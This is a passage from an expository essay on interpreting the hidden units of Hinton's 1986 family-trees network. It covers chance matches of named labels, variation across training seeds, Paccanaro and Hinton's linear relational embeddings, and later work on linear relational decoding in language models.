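According to the exercise, Hinton's network developed more systematic patterns because it had far fewer hidden units and trained for much longer. This is plausible, and the corrected training time makes the contrast greater. But the simulation differs from the 1986 network in learning rule, connections and size, so it does not show which of these matters.

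### A network that received the features as input

Piercey and Dawson labelled their hidden units more thoroughly than anyone else, but their input already supplied most of the features. They used six copies of the family tree and the input code described earlier, which has digits for family, sex and generation. All six hidden units received both the person and the relationship, so there were no separate person units. They trained one network on all 312 questions, which took 2,734 sweeps, and held none back for testing.

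Their units also differed from logistic ones. Each was most active when its total input was close to a particular value, and less active on either side. When the experimenters plotted a unit's activity for all 312 questions, the points fell into separate bands, each of which they could describe by what its questions had in common.

Two of the six units dealt only with family. One had six bands, each containing the 52 questions about a single family. The other had separate bands for families 1, 5 and 6 and a common band for the remaining three. Both closely resemble nationality units, though the input and output coded family with the same three digits. Piercey and Dawson compared the two units to a network that compresses three digits into two activities and then restores them.

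The other four units made the same distinctions in all six trees, regardless of family. One of them had a band with all 156 questions whose answer is a man, much like the relation unit that Hinton said was devoted to the sex of the answer. Most of the other bands could not be described simply. For example, one combined questions about the wife or husband of one person with questions about the father or mother of another.

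The network identified people by combining these bands. For Victoria's father, each of the four units narrowed the possibilities, and only Christopher fit all four bands. For her mother, three units stayed in the same bands and the fourth changed, leaving only Penelope. This is coarse coding, in which several units that each respond to many things together identify one.

Piercey and Dawson argued that even the two family units worked this way. The second unit has a band that contains only questions about family 5, so "family 5" is an accurate name for it. But they argued that without the first family unit, the second could not produce the right family in the output, because the output units need activity from both. They gave no scores for a network with the first unit removed. If they are right, we can't tell what a unit can do alone from a name that accurately describes when it responds.

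## How often do nameable units appear, and was the published run typical?

Hinton's diagram shows that training can put nationality, generation and branch on separate units of one network. Finding out how often this happens would require training the network many times from different starting weights and counting the runs in which such units appear. There is no such count in the two 1986 papers, Hinton's 1989 survey, his 2012 lecture or the reruns. The closest figure comes from the 100 networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, but they counted directions that treat the two families alike, whether or not those directions had a name.

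The published run had all three types of unit (nationality, generation and branch), so finding one type in many runs would not show that the published run was typical. If each type appeared in 60% of runs, independently of the others, all three would appear together in only about 22%.

### The record behind the diagram

The conference paper describes two complete runs and shows the person weights of one network. Hinton didn't say which run the weights came from or describe the units of the other. In the caption to the weight diagram in the *Nature* letter, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the network generalises correctly to the four held-out facts, which fits only the run with the better score. The named units have the same numbers in both papers, so the papers probably show the same network.

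Later accounts report no further runs. Hinton republished the paper under the same title in 1989, as a chapter in a book edited by R. G. M. Morris. Blank, who cites a 1990 version, reports only two trials, with scores of three and four. The entry in the UCI Machine Learning Repository also mentions two passes.

But Hinton must have trained more than two networks. He tried several learning rates and momentum values before settling on the published ones, and each attempt would have needed some training. He also reported how long learning took without weight decay, so he must have trained at least one network without it, and neither paper shows that network's person weights. The table lists the choices that could have affected how readable the published units are.

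| Choice | What Hinton wrote about it | Likely effect on readable units |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The most successful of several learning procedures he had tried | Unclear, since he didn't define success |
| Learning rate and momentum | He tried several values | Probably small |
| Weight decay | It makes the weights easier to interpret | Favours them, though mildly |
| Six person units | The layout is "somewhat arbitrary" | Forces people to share units |
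| One-hot inputs | They remove cues to the features | Works against them |
| Which network to show | Nothing | Unknown |
| Which names to use | No list of candidates fixed in advance | Makes a match easier |

Nothing in the papers, the survey or the lecture shows that Hinton trained many networks and published the one with the clearest units. The technical report he cited for his learning rate and momentum is about speed and stability.

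There is also some evidence that Hinton didn't simply name whatever he saw. Before presenting any weights, he gave "male" and "old" as examples of features that a unit might represent. The network had a unit for generation but none for sex, which he reported as a surprise. This is weaker evidence than a prediction because he wrote the paper after seeing the results, but he would have left out the missing unit if he had wanted to hide failed expectations.

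A single diagram is weak evidence of how often the three names appear, so whether he selected the run matters less than one might think. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all runs produces the three names. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any $q$ above 2.5%. If the published network was the clearer of two, the lower limit drops to about 1.3%, and if it was the clearest of ten, to about 0.25%. All these limits are so low that the result could be either common or rare.

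In his 1989 survey, just before the section on the family trees, Hinton wrote that a task typically has "a very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions", to explain why training rarely gets stuck in a bad one. He didn't say whether the family-trees task has many such solutions, but if it does, two networks could both answer every training question correctly and have quite different units.

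### How easily chance produces a name

Suppose that a unit is on for 12 people and off for the other 12. There are

$$\binom{24}{12}=2{,}704{,}156$$

ways to choose the people for whom it is on. Two of these match nationality exactly, one with the English on and one with the Italians on, so a random half-and-half split does so about once in 1.35 million times. (The figure of one in eight million given earlier is for 24 separate coin tosses, which need not produce equal halves.) For a unit with three levels, an exact match is rarer still. A random division into groups of eight, 12 and four, the sizes of the three generations, matches them about once in 1.34 billion times.

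Observers are often less strict than this. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether a unit is on or off for each person, and that an observer accepts a two-way label if it, or its reverse, fits at least 18 of the 24. The probability is

$$\frac{2}{2^{24}}\sum_{k=18}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\approx 0.023$$

With six units and four labels to try, such as nationality, sex, branch and "grandparent or not", the observer makes 24 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1-(1-0.023)^{24}$, or about 42%. They aren't independent, because every label is compared with the same six units. Overlap between labels can lower the figure but can't raise it above about 43%.

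| People the label must fit | One unit and one label | At least one match in 24 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 350,000 |
| 22 or more | 0.004% | 0.09% |
| 20 or more | 0.15% | 3.6% |
| 18 or more | 2.3% | 42% |
| 16 or more | 15% | 98% |

Unit 1 splits people perfectly by nationality, so it belongs in the top row. The "noisy" generation units that jerryy33 found are harder to place, because a unit that fits 22 people and one that fits 17 could both look noisy.

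An observer who chooses the label after seeing the weights can accept more divisions of the family, especially for "branch". Christopher, Penelope, Arthur and Victoria would be on one side, and Andrew, Christine, James and Jennifer on the other. The grandchildren could go together on either side. Margaret and Charles could each join their spouse's side or, if branch means descent from one couple or the other, both could go on the side opposite that couple's descendants. Someone could reasonably call any of the six resulting divisions "branch".

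Even if any of the six will do, an exact match is rare, at about one in 1.4 million for a single unit. But accepting any of the six raises the chance of a loose match, at 18 of 24, from 2.3% to 7.9%. For unit 6, Hinton's lecture establishes where the in-laws belong but not where the grandchildren do.

### Trained weights are not separate coin tosses

These calculations make a match look more impressive than it is, because training doesn't set the 24 weights independently. It tends to give similar patterns to people whose answers never conflict. Each family has six such pairs: the two founding couples; Arthur and Victoria; James and Jennifer; Margaret and Charles; and the two grandchildren.

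Suppose the two members of each pair always fall on the same side of a unit, so that 12 coin tosses place all 24 people. An exact match with nationality then occurs once in 2,048 times instead of once in eight million. A fit of at least 18 people, which now means at least nine pairs, occurs 15% of the time instead of 2.3%.

The effect is larger for generation, because the network also treats corresponding English and Italian people alike. If they have equal weights, a unit has only six separate values, one for each kind of pair. If each value is high, middle or low at random, the unit matches the three generations exactly, in one direction or the other, about once in 365 times. With six units, the chance of at least one match is about 1.6%, which is low but far higher than one in 1.34 billion.

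Once a layer of six units has grouped the people sensibly, some unit may match a familiar label by luck. This possibility weakens the claim that one unit came to represent generation for a reason. It doesn't weaken the claim that the network learned who resembles whom, because the similar weights are a result of training.

### What happens in other networks trained from several seeds

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) counted readable units over many runs on a different task. Their standard network had 500 binary inputs and one hidden layer, and learned to sort 500 examples into ten categories. The examples in a category shared a block of ones, and the rest of each input was random. They counted a hidden unit as readable, or a "local code", if a gap of more than 0.05 separated all its activities for one category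 from all its activities for the other nine.

Usually no more than 10% of the hidden units passed this test. When Gale and colleagues trained the standard network 220 times, the number of local codes ranged from 8 to 34 and averaged 18.4. All their networks sorted the examples perfectly, so the number of local codes can vary fourfold between networks that do the task equally well. A diagram of just one of them could have badly misled readers about the usual number.

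The number of local codes also depended on the training setup. Gale and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step. With 90% switched off, the average rose to 73.8 local codes, but individual networks had anywhere from 0 to 125. Local codes became very rare when each category had its own output unit. They also became rarer as the experimenters damaged more of the block that the members of a category shared, and a curve fitted to the results reaches zero when about 40% of the block is missing.

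The survey is good evidence that the number of nameable units can change a great deal with the seed and the design of the task, but its percentages don't apply to the family trees. The last two results seem to count against Hinton's units because his network has a separate output unit for each person, and the input patterns of two English people have no active unit in common. But in the survey, the hidden codes and the output units stood for the same ten categories, so a local code in the hidden layer would have duplicated one in the output. No output unit in the family-trees network stands for "Italian" or "grandparent", and the English people resemble each other in the answers to questions about them, not in their inputs.

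Runs can also differ in ways unrelated to single units. In *Beware of the beginnings*, Mehrer, Kriegeskorte and Kietzmann (2018) trained two image-recognition networks from different random starting weights. The networks scored 76% and 76.5% on the test. The researchers showed both networks 1,000 images and compared which images produced similar patterns in each layer. The patterns of similarity matched closely in the early layers and much less in the later ones. The difference was about as large as when two networks started from the same weights but learned from different images.

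This comparison ignores rotations, so mixing units, as with U and V earlier, would not have affected it. The equivalent in the family-trees network would be for Colin's pattern to be close to Charlotte's in one run but closer to Arthur's in another. But there are two reasons to expect less of this variation in Hinton's network. First, it had about six weights per fact, while the image networks had about 18 million weights for at most 50,000 training images, or at least 360 per image. Mehrer and colleagues warned that this high ratio might limit their findings. Second, they found that different runs agreed better when the units' activity had upper and lower limits, as it does in logistic units.

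Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, again found substantial differences in internal representations when they changed only the starting weights. Starting weights can also affect a network's behaviour. *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* compares 60 people on a digit-recognition task with 60 networks that differed in their starting weights. The networks varied significantly, as people do, on a task that measured accuracy, confidence and response time. These measures cover only behaviour, so they don't show whether the same units recur.

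Features can also recur across networks as directions rather than single units. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) examines how large language models represent family trees such as that of the Kennedys. The strongest principal component was often gender, and the next ones carried some information about generation. Hinton named a generation unit, but he expected to find gender and did not. His twelve relationships made the first person's sex redundant, whereas language models learn from text that constantly refers to people as "he" and "she". A feature that recurs across networks trained on one task may therefore be missing from networks trained on another, even if both tasks involve families.

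### How to count fairly

Runs to count how often nameable units appear should use Hinton's tree and recipe, with logistic units, derivatives summed over the facts, weight decay, and about 15,000 sweeps, consistent with the corrected training time. Each run should have new random starting weights and a new random choice of held-out facts. The ten seeds of the 2026 rerun can't be used for this count because the rerun changed both the tree and the recipe.

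The rate at which nameable units appear should also be calculated with failed runs included. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that training very rarely gets stuck in poor local minima, which are settings of the weights where every small change makes the error worse. They had seen this only in networks with just enough connections for the task. But jerryy33 warns that networks as small as these can easily get stuck, and four of cybertronai's ten runs never learned all their training facts. cybertronai wondered whether Hinton had a better success rate, but couldn't tell without his failure statistics. If all six successful networks and none of the failed ones had a nationality unit, the rate would be 100% among networks that learned the task but 60% among all runs, and a reader would need both figures.

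Before training starts, the experimenters should write down the labels and what counts as a match. The labels should include nationality, the three levels of generation and one of the six versions of branch. They should also include sex as a check, because the person units should usually fail to match it. If they matched sex as often as nationality, the criterion would be too loose. Gale and colleagues' rule, which requires no overlap and a minimum gap, would work for two-way labels and could be applied at both boundaries for generation. Two half-strength copies of a nationality unit should count as one label found.

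The experimenters would then need to know how many matches to expect by chance. A common control is to shuffle the labels among the people at random and repeat the whole count. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) uses this control on academic text that a language model wrote in the role of people of different nationalities. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, identified nationality with 96.8% accuracy, which fell to 49.9% with shuffled labels. For another label, the role of the supposed writer, the shuffled accuracy was 57.5%, so measuring the chance level is better than assuming it is half.

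For the family trees, shuffling individuals would be too weak a control, because it separates couples and siblings whom training has made alike. One could shuffle whole pairs instead, but a better test of single units is to rotate the trained network's patterns. This would mean applying a random rotation to the table of weights from the 24 people to the six person units, then counting how many of the six new columns can be named. A rotation preserves every distance between people and changes only the mixture of features in each column. If the real units were nameable no more often than the rotated ones, the names would describe the layer as a whole, and a particular unit would match a name only by chance.

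Directions need a count of their own, and a stricter one. Ranking 24 people by one unit's weights gives 23 places to divide them into two groups, so six units offer at most 138 divisions. Weighted sums of the six units offer far more. Unless the 24 patterns happen to line up in some special way, the number of divisions is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\binom{23}{k}=145{,}498$$

Of the roughly 8.4 million ways to divide 24 people into two groups, about 1 in 58 fit some direction perfectly, but only about 1 in 61,000 fit some single unit. Experimenters should therefore test whether a direction predicts the labels of people they did not use to find it. When the label is generation or branch, they should leave out corresponding English and Italian people together, because the network represents them so similarly that one person's label would reveal the other's.

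With 100 networks, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If none of the 100 had all three names, the true rate would probably be below 4%. Repeating the count without weight decay and with other layer sizes would be useful, since Hinton chose both. *Investigating Representation Universality* also reports training networks on family trees with different sizes of decoder, the part that turns the internal patterns into answers. Networks with too small a decoder couldn't learn their training facts, while those with too large a decoder learned them almost perfectly but did worse on new ones. The size of Hinton's central layer, 12 units, may likewise have influenced what the person units had to encode.

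The computing would take very little time. cybertronai's main run took about two seconds for 10,000 sweeps on a single processor core. At that speed, 1,000 networks could each train for 15,000 sweeps in less than an hour.

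## What became of the units in relational embeddings?

Around 2000, Hinton returned to the family trees with Alberto Paccanaro. Their model represents each person as a vector (a list of numbers) instead of using hidden units, and each relationship as a matrix, a square table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Multiplying the matrix for "has-father" by Colin's vector should give a vector close to James's. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) looked for nationality and generation in the numbers of these vectors, much as Hinton had looked for them in the six person units.

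Relational embeddings were meant to fix two weaknesses of the 1986 network. It did poorly when more than four facts were missing from training. It also had two patterns for each person, one for when the person appeared in a question and one for when the person was the answer, and nothing made the two agree. The new model uses a single vector for both roles. Christopher and Penelope, who are Arthur's father and mother, can no longer share a pattern as they could in the 1986 person units, because the answers to "Arthur's father" and "Arthur's mother" have to be different points.

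The model is also smaller than the 1986 network, which had 576 weights. It represents each of the 24 people with three numbers and each of the twelve relationships with a 3 × 3 matrix, for a total of 180 numbers.

Paccanaro and Hinton introduced the method with a simpler task, adding and subtracting on a clock face with ten numbers. A hand-built solution spaces the numbers 36 degrees apart on a circle, so that "+3" is a turn of 108 degrees. The model learned a solution of this kind from 70 of the 90 facts and answered all 90 correctly.

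### Why wrong answers must be pushed away

The obvious way to train such a model is to make the squared distance between the product and the right answer as small as possible. But there is a trivial way to do that. If every vector is zero, every product is zero too, and all the distances vanish. Paccanaro and Hinton found that the vectors did shrink to zero when they trained the model this way. They therefore maximised a different quantity:

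$$G=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{K_c}\,\log\frac{e^{-\lVert R^c a^c-b^c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{v_i\in V}e^{-\lVert R^c a^c-v_i\rVert^2}}$$

Here $c$ runs over the training facts, counted as triples, so Colin's two aunts count separately. $a^c$ is the vector of the first person, $R^c$ the matrix of the relationship and $b^c$ the vector of the right answer. The numerator is 1 if the product $R^c a^c$ equals $b^c$ and falls quickly as the distance between them grows. The denominator adds up the same quantity for all the people in $V$, including the right answer. The fraction is therefore the right answer's share of this total, and one can read it as a probability. $K_c$ is the number of right answers to the question, so each of Colin's aunts gets half the usual weight.

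If all 24 vectors are zero, everyone gets a share of 1/24 and each triple with a single right answer contributes about −3.2 to the total. A perfect answer contributes 0, so collapsing the vectors to zero no longer gives the best total. To raise the fraction, training has to move the product towards the right person and away from everybody else. Training also continues after the right person is the nearest, as Paccanaro and Hinton pointed out in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (2000). If possible, it goes on until that person is several standard deviations closer than anyone else.

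The technical report lists all 24 distances for the question about Colin's aunts. Jennifer is 1.61 from the product and Margaret 1.65. The next closest person is Emma, an Italian grandmother, at 3.06. Putting these distances into the formula gives Jennifer a share of 54%, Margaret 46% and the other 22 people together just over 0.1%. Colin's mother, Victoria, is 6.69 away, although the rules for nationality, generation and sex don't distinguish her from his aunts.

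Because of the denominator, a product can sometimes score better by overshooting the right answer if this takes it even further from the wrong ones. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton therefore raised the denominator to a power $\alpha$ and lowered $\alpha$ from 1 towards 0 during training. At 0 only the squared distance to the right answer is left, but by then the vectors are far enough apart that they don't collapse. For questions with two answers, $\alpha$ has to stay above 0, because otherwise the vectors for Jennifer and Margaret would merge into one point.

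### What they saw in the vectors

Paccanaro and Hinton first tried an easier version of the task, with six relationships that ignore sex, such as "spouse" and "parent". Two numbers per person were not quite enough, and the model made 14 errors on the 112 triples, but the numbers were easy to interpret. The first had three levels, one for each generation, and the second was negative for the English and positive for the Italians.

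Christopher and Penelope had identical vectors, as did Andrew and Christine, and Colin and Charlotte. The matrix for "spouse" therefore mapped Christopher's vector to Penelope's, which was the same as his own. Hinton had expected such a relationship to create pressure to encode sex, but two numbers per vector were too few to do so, and the model made errors instead. With three numbers, it got all 112 triples right.

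Each Italian's vector was the exact negative of the corresponding English person's. A matrix that takes $a$ to $b$ also takes $-a$ to $-b$, so the matrices that give the right answers for the English family also give them for the Italian family.

This affects what the names mean. English grandchildren have large positive values on the "generation" number, so Italian grandchildren must have large negative ones, on the same side of zero as the English grandparents. The number sorts people by generation only within one family, and interpreting it requires knowing the person's nationality. By contrast, Hinton's unit 2 had the same three levels for both families.

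On the original twelve relationships, three numbers per person were enough to learn all 112 triples. The families were again symmetric about the origin. The distances for Colin's aunts agree with this, since the two people furthest from the product are Doralice and Grazia, the Italian counterparts of Jennifer and Margaret. (Paccanaro and Hinton had renamed the Italians after members of Paccanaro's family.)

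Papers describe the three numbers differently. *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* describes the sign of the third number as "(almost)" a feature for nationality. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts from Relational Data*, Paccanaro called the second and third numbers "almost perfect features" of generation and nationality, respectively. Neither paper gives a measure of fit or a name for the first number.

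The model did much better on missing facts than the 1986 network. It got all 12 held-out triples right, even when they included both facts about Colin's aunts. With the revised objective, it could generally complete all 112 triples after training on 84 of them. Paccanaro and Hinton also trained it to answer "don't know" when no known person was close enough to the product. After training on 88 triples, with 24 further examples to set the thresholds, this version responded correctly to all 288 possible questions, including the 184 for which the correct response was "don't know".

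They repeated the experiments from different starting points and with different random selections of facts, but did not say how many runs they made for the small trees. They reported that different runs led to different solutions, which almost always generalised equally well. Their comparison is a little unfair to the 1986 network, because they wrote that it and a later network typically made one or two errors on four held-out facts, whereas the 1986 network made no errors in one of Hinton's two runs and one error in the other.

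A larger test used 644 triples about 49 people from five generations of Paccanaro's own family. With six numbers per person, the model got 635 triples right. The third number encoded generation. It was negative for generations 1, 3 and 5 and positive for 2 and 4, and within each group it moved closer to zero with each later generation. Sorting people by this number would put the generations in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, so it distinguishes the generations but does not rank them from oldest to youngest.

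With eight-number vectors, Paccanaro saw a clear division between men and women, as expected when one vector has to serve in both roles. Other properties were only "partially identifiable", and their descriptions are much narrower than "generation" or "branch". For example, one number was positive for second-generation women with children and negative for those without.

Paccanaro also ran a test close to the one suggested earlier for Hinton's network, in which a new person is added. He removed all 14 triples about his father, Pietro, trained the model, and then added back only the fact that Pietro was Alberto's father. After 80 more steps of training, the model answered all 644 triples correctly. The other vectors could also change during those steps, so the test was less strict than one with everything else fixed. Some facts also help more than others. In an earlier version of the test,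 naming the man's wife was enough to place him, but naming one of his nephews left five errors.

### Turning the axes

Suppose that we code each person by hand as three numbers: generation, a constant 1, and nationality (+1 for English, −1 for Italian). Colin is then (3, 1, 1). The matrix for "has-father" subtracts 1 from the generation and leaves the rest alone:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

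The constant is needed because a matrix can only multiply and add the numbers already in the vector. The result is the code for an English person of the middle generation, which is too coarse to single out James, though what each number represents is clear.

Now turn all the vectors by 45 degrees in the plane of generation and nationality. In matrix terms, we multiply each vector by

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.71&0&-0.71\\0&1&0\\0.71&0&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

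The constant stays as it is, and the other two numbers change as follows:

| People | Generation | Nationality | First number after turning | Third number after turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, oldest | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| English, middle | 2 | +1 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| English, youngest | 3 | +1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Italian, oldest | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Italian, middle | 2 | −1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
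| Italian, youngest | 3 | −1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The first number now mixes generation and nationality, as unit U did earlier. To keep the answers right, we also replace each relationship's matrix $R$ by $QRQ^{\mathsf T}$, where $Q^{\mathsf T}$ turns vectors back again. For "has-father" this gives

$$QRQ^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.71&0\\0&1&0\\0&-0.71&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which subtracts 0.71 from both the first and the third number. Colin's new vector is (1.41, 1, 2.83), and the new matrix takes it to (0.71, 1, 2.12), the new code for the English middle generation.

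The same holds for any rotation and any set of facts. Turning back and then turning again cancels out, so $(QRQ^{\mathsf T})(Qa)=Q(Ra)$, and a rotation doesn't change the distance between two points:

$$\lVert QRQ^{\mathsf T}Qa-Qb\rVert=\lVert Q(Ra-b)\rVert=\lVert Ra-b\rVert$$

The objective $G$ depends only on these distances, so the turned solution has exactly the same value. It gives the same answers to all questions, trained or held out. Weight decay doesn't favour either version, because this model lacks the logistic curve that gave single units a slight advantage in the 1986 network.

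Training does not favour any rotation either. Rotating the starting values rotates each step of gradient ascent in the same way, so training ends at the rotated solution. If the random starting values favour no direction, every rotation of a solution is therefore equally likely.

Paccanaro and Hinton may have found numbers that almost matched nationality and generation partly because they used only three dimensions. A random direction has a 40% chance of lying within 30 degrees of an axis in three dimensions, but only about a 2% chance in eight. A match within 30 degrees can be enough for the sign of a number to separate two well-spaced families. This explanation fits their remark that features were sometimes recognisable when they used a small number of dimensions.

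If one of the numbers in each person's vector matches nationality, some direction in the space separates the two families. Any rotation preserves that separation and the distances between people. But the direction lines up with one of the axes only because of the starting values. The alignment doesn't mean that training gave nationality a number of its own, because an equally good solution has the same direction running diagonally across all three axes.

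Even the distances can differ from run to run. In the 2000 solution to the clock task, "+1" was a turn of 108 degrees and "+3" a turn of 36 degrees the other way, so the numbers ran around the circle in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. In a run that Paccanaro published later, they were in the ordinary order. Both runs answered all 90 questions correctly, but 0 lies next to 3 and 7 in the first and next to 1 and 9 in the second, so no rotation turns one arrangement into the other. Anyone who concluded from a single run that the model places consecutive numbers close together could easily have been wrong.

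Paccanaro also built a non-linear version, which he described as equivalent in design to the 1986 network except that it also learns the codes for people at the output. It has a layer of logistic units between the question and the answer. Trained on 100 triples, with three numbers per person, it completed all 112. The logistic units restrict how the middle layer can mix its features, but the people's vectors can still rotate freely because the weights into and out of that layer can compensate.

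### People as matrices

Sutskever and Hinton (2008), in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, represented people by matrices too. Each person and each relationship is a 4 × 4 matrix, and multiplying the matrix for "has-father" by Colin's should give something close to James's. The objective is the same as before, with the distance between two matrices measured by the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

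One advantage is that each relationship needs fewer numbers. A person's table and a relationship's table each have 16, whereas in the earlier model, a person with 16 numbers would require a matrix of 256 for each relationship. The more important advantage is that relationships now have the same form as people, so the model can also learn facts about relationships.

On the ordinary task, Sutskever and Hinton held out 10, 20 or 30 of the 112 triples, using five random selections for each number. The model averaged 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0 errors respectively. All six errors with 20 triples held out came from one of the five selections. Sutskever and Hinton attributed the improvement over Hinton's 1986 network, whose units could only add up their inputs, to the shared code for questions and answers and to the multiplication built into the model.

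They then added a relationship between relationships, "opposite sex", which links "has-father" with "has-mother", "has-aunt" with "has-uncle", and so on. They removed every fact that used "has-father" and left only its opposite-sex link to "has-mother". To answer "Colin has-father", the model had to work out the whole matrix for "has-father" from that link.

For facts of this kind they went back to the plain squared distance. The original objective had failed in a similar experiment with arithmetic because it only requires a product to be closer to the right matrix than to any other. That is enough to identify the answer, but a slightly inaccurate matrix no longer works when it is applied to a person. The plain distance no longer caused a collapse because the ordinary facts still used the original objective, which kept the matrices apart.

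| Relationship known only by its counterpart | Test triples | Errors in each of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| has-father | 12 | 0, 12, 0, 0, 0 |
| has-aunt | 8 | 4, 8, 4, 0, 4 |
| has-sister | 6 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| has-nephew | 8 | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 |

For "has-father" and "has-nephew", each run of the model got either every test question right or every one wrong. All the runs had learned their training facts without error and differed only in their random starting values. A single published run could therefore have shown either complete success or complete failure.

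Sutskever and Hinton didn't name any of the 16 entries, and there would have been little point in trying, because replacing every matrix $M$ in the model with $QMQ^{\mathsf T}$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, changes the entries but keeps all the products and distances consistent. Nothing in their training favoured one set of axes over another, since the starting values came from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction and the weight decay penalised the sum of squares. The 1986 network had a single relation unit devoted to the sex of the answer, whereas in this model a whole matrix changes that sex and would do so however the axes were rotated.

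### From family trees to knowledge graphs and language models

Collections of facts in the form subject, relationship, object are also called knowledge graphs. Many knowledge-graph embeddings, the models that fill in missing facts, share the basic design of Paccanaro and Hinton's model. In RESCAL each relationship is a matrix, and in TransE it is a vector added to the subject's, so "has-father" could be a step of −1 along the direction for generation. Rotating the axes changes no answers in either model, provided that TransE uses straight-line distance. In DistMult, however, each relationship only scales each number in the subject's vector separately. A general rotation would break that pattern, so individual numbers do have a special role, though they need not match familiar concepts.

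Researchers have since asked whether large language models retrieve facts in a similar way. After a model processes "Miles Davis", and before it reaches the word "plays", it has a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand activities. In 2024 Hernandez and colleagues found that, for some relationships, multiplying this state by one matrix and adding a fixed offset gives a good approximation of the state from which the model produces the answer. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes that the offset and an extra scaling factor are departures from the original linear relational embedding. The offset plays the same role as the constant 1 in the worked example.

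Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested this with 28 relationships on OLMo-3-7B, a language model with openly available training materials. For each relationship they took eight subjects, calculated how small changes in the subject's state would change the model's final state, and averaged the results into one matrix. They then counted how often the matrix gave the same top word as the model, whether or not that word was correct. Agreement was 87.5% for the capitals of countries but only 7.5% for people's fathers. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because they chose the layer and scaling factor using the same subjects they scored the matrix on.

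"Has-father" was easy in the family trees, where it moves up one generation and the answer is one of 24 people. In the language model, the answers are hundreds of different names, and few subjects share one. Rohweder and colleagues argued that success depends mostly on what the subject's state already contains. They used a second method to read from that state what the model would output after a neutral prompt that mentions no relationship ("... is known for"). The higher this method ranked the model's later answer, the higher the agreement score tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 28 relationships.

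Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained their linear maps directly instead of calculating them from small changes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B sentences from four datasets and asked about properties such as tense or truthfulness. The map used the model's state after processing the sentence alone to predict the probabilities the model would assign to the possible answers when also given the question. For tense, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. Results also varied with the layer and the wording of the question.

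*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such maps, namely that a subject's state contains the answer to each relationship as a separate linear component. Its experiments fit a map on 80% of the subjects and test it on the other 20%, so a map can't succeed by memorising particular subjects. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the maps for different relationships overlap a good deal. Many extract a broad property, such as the country something belongs to, rather than representing one distinct relationship.

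The five papers report findings about directions and maps, and none of these findings depends on a single unit having an identifiable meaning. This type of test could not reveal such a unit, because a suitably adjusted matrix would give the same predictions from any reversible mixture of the activities.
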